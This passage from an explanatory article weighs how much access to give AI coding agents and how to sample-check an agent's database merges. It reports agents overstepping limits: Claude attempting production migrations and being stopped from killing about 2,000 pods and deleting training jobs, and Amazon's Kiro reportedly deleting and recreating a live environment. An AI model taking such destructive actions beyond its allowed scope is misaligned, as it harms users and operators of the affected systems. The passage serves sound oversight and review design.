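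Anthropic's practice may look like a third position, since its agents routinely have enough access to take down an internal service. Its engineers say this access makes developers more productive. They give no accident rate, so their account shows that one well-equipped company accepts the risk, but not how large the risk is. Anthropic has recorded near misses. Its log of agent misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations against a production database. In another case, auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of graphics processors.

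Clinton writes that an internal agent now produces more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submit for review. The agent works in temporary virtual machines that hold no production keys, and a person still reviews each change before it is merged. So Anthropic allows broad access for some work but keeps the sandbox, the promotion step and the human reviewer for the rest.

The choice between these positions should depend on how soon the organisation would notice a mistake and how fully it could undo it. If an agent restarts the wrong web server, monitoring shows the fault within minutes and the server comes back by itself. An agent can reasonably restart servers without approval, provided that a limit stops it from restarting them all at once. A wrong merge may go unnoticed until the next invoice and becomes harder to undo with every new order. The firm should have a person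 approve the merges, even though each one is a smaller event than a restart.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

People on both sides of this dispute have cited a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Standard in Hong Kong, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the company's AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and could make changes without review.

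Amazon has confirmed only part of this. In its statement, it acknowledged a December interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and called this user error and "not AI". It said the newspaper's claim of a second outage was entirely false. It did not say in the statement how long the interruption lasted or what Kiro did. GeekWire notes that Amazon also reported that no customers had asked about the interruption.

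The confirmed facts are that a role allowed more than it should have and a live service went down. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same failure. That may well be true, and it is a reason to keep permissions narrow for people and tools alike. But an engineer with the same role might not have chosen to delete the environment. Since the interruption, Amazon has required peer review for production access, so a second person must agree before anyone gets it.

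### How many merges the manager should read

Two of the firm's 400 merges will come back because of weekend edits, and 12 of the remaining 398 are wrong. Reading all 398 at two minutes each would take the manager more than 13 hours, and few people would read the last hundred as carefully as the first. The manager could read a random sample instead.

If the manager reads n merges, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong merge is:

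1 − C(386, n) ÷ C(398, n)

C(386, n) is the number of ways to choose n merges from the 386 right ones, and C(398, n) is the number of ways to choose n from the whole list of 398.

| Merges read | Chance that at least one is wrong | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 20 minutes |
| 50 | 81% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 87 | 95% | 2 hours 54 minutes |
| 398 | 100% | 13 hours 16 minutes |

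Ten merges are too small a sample, even if all ten are good. The promotion service should freeze the list of merges and then choose the sample itself, so that the agent cannot influence which ones the manager reads.

The table's figures hold only if the manager recognises every wrong merge in the sample. If the manager recognises only half of them, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 50 falls from 81 to about 54 per cent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests testing reviewers by planting known mistakes in an agent's output and counting how many they catch. The firm might add five false merges to the manager's sample, which the service would have to remove before it applied any changes. The paper also recommends moving reviewers between tasks to limit fatigue, and advises against choosing a reviewer who benefits from approval, such as a manager with a target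 for clearing duplicates.

If the manager finds the father and son in the sample, rejecting only that merge and approving the rest would be a mistake. A sample of 50 contains only one or two of the 12 wrong merges on average, so ten or more would still go into the live database.

The manager should hold the whole list and find out why the agent got this merge wrong. Here the agent had treated a shared name and address as proof of a match. A program outside the sandbox can then find every other merge based on the same evidence for the manager to read. The agent, or the people who wrote its instructions, should correct the matching rule, perhaps by also requiring a date of birth. The revised list goes through the promotion checks again, and the manager reads a new random sample, because the new rule may have introduced new errors.

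A list can contain errors even when a sample from it has none. Even if 20 of the 398 merges were wrong, a sample of 50 would miss them all about 6 per cent of the time. If the corrected rule leaves just two wrong merges, the manager will probably miss both. The firm will then have to rely on the stored copies of the old records and on customer complaints.
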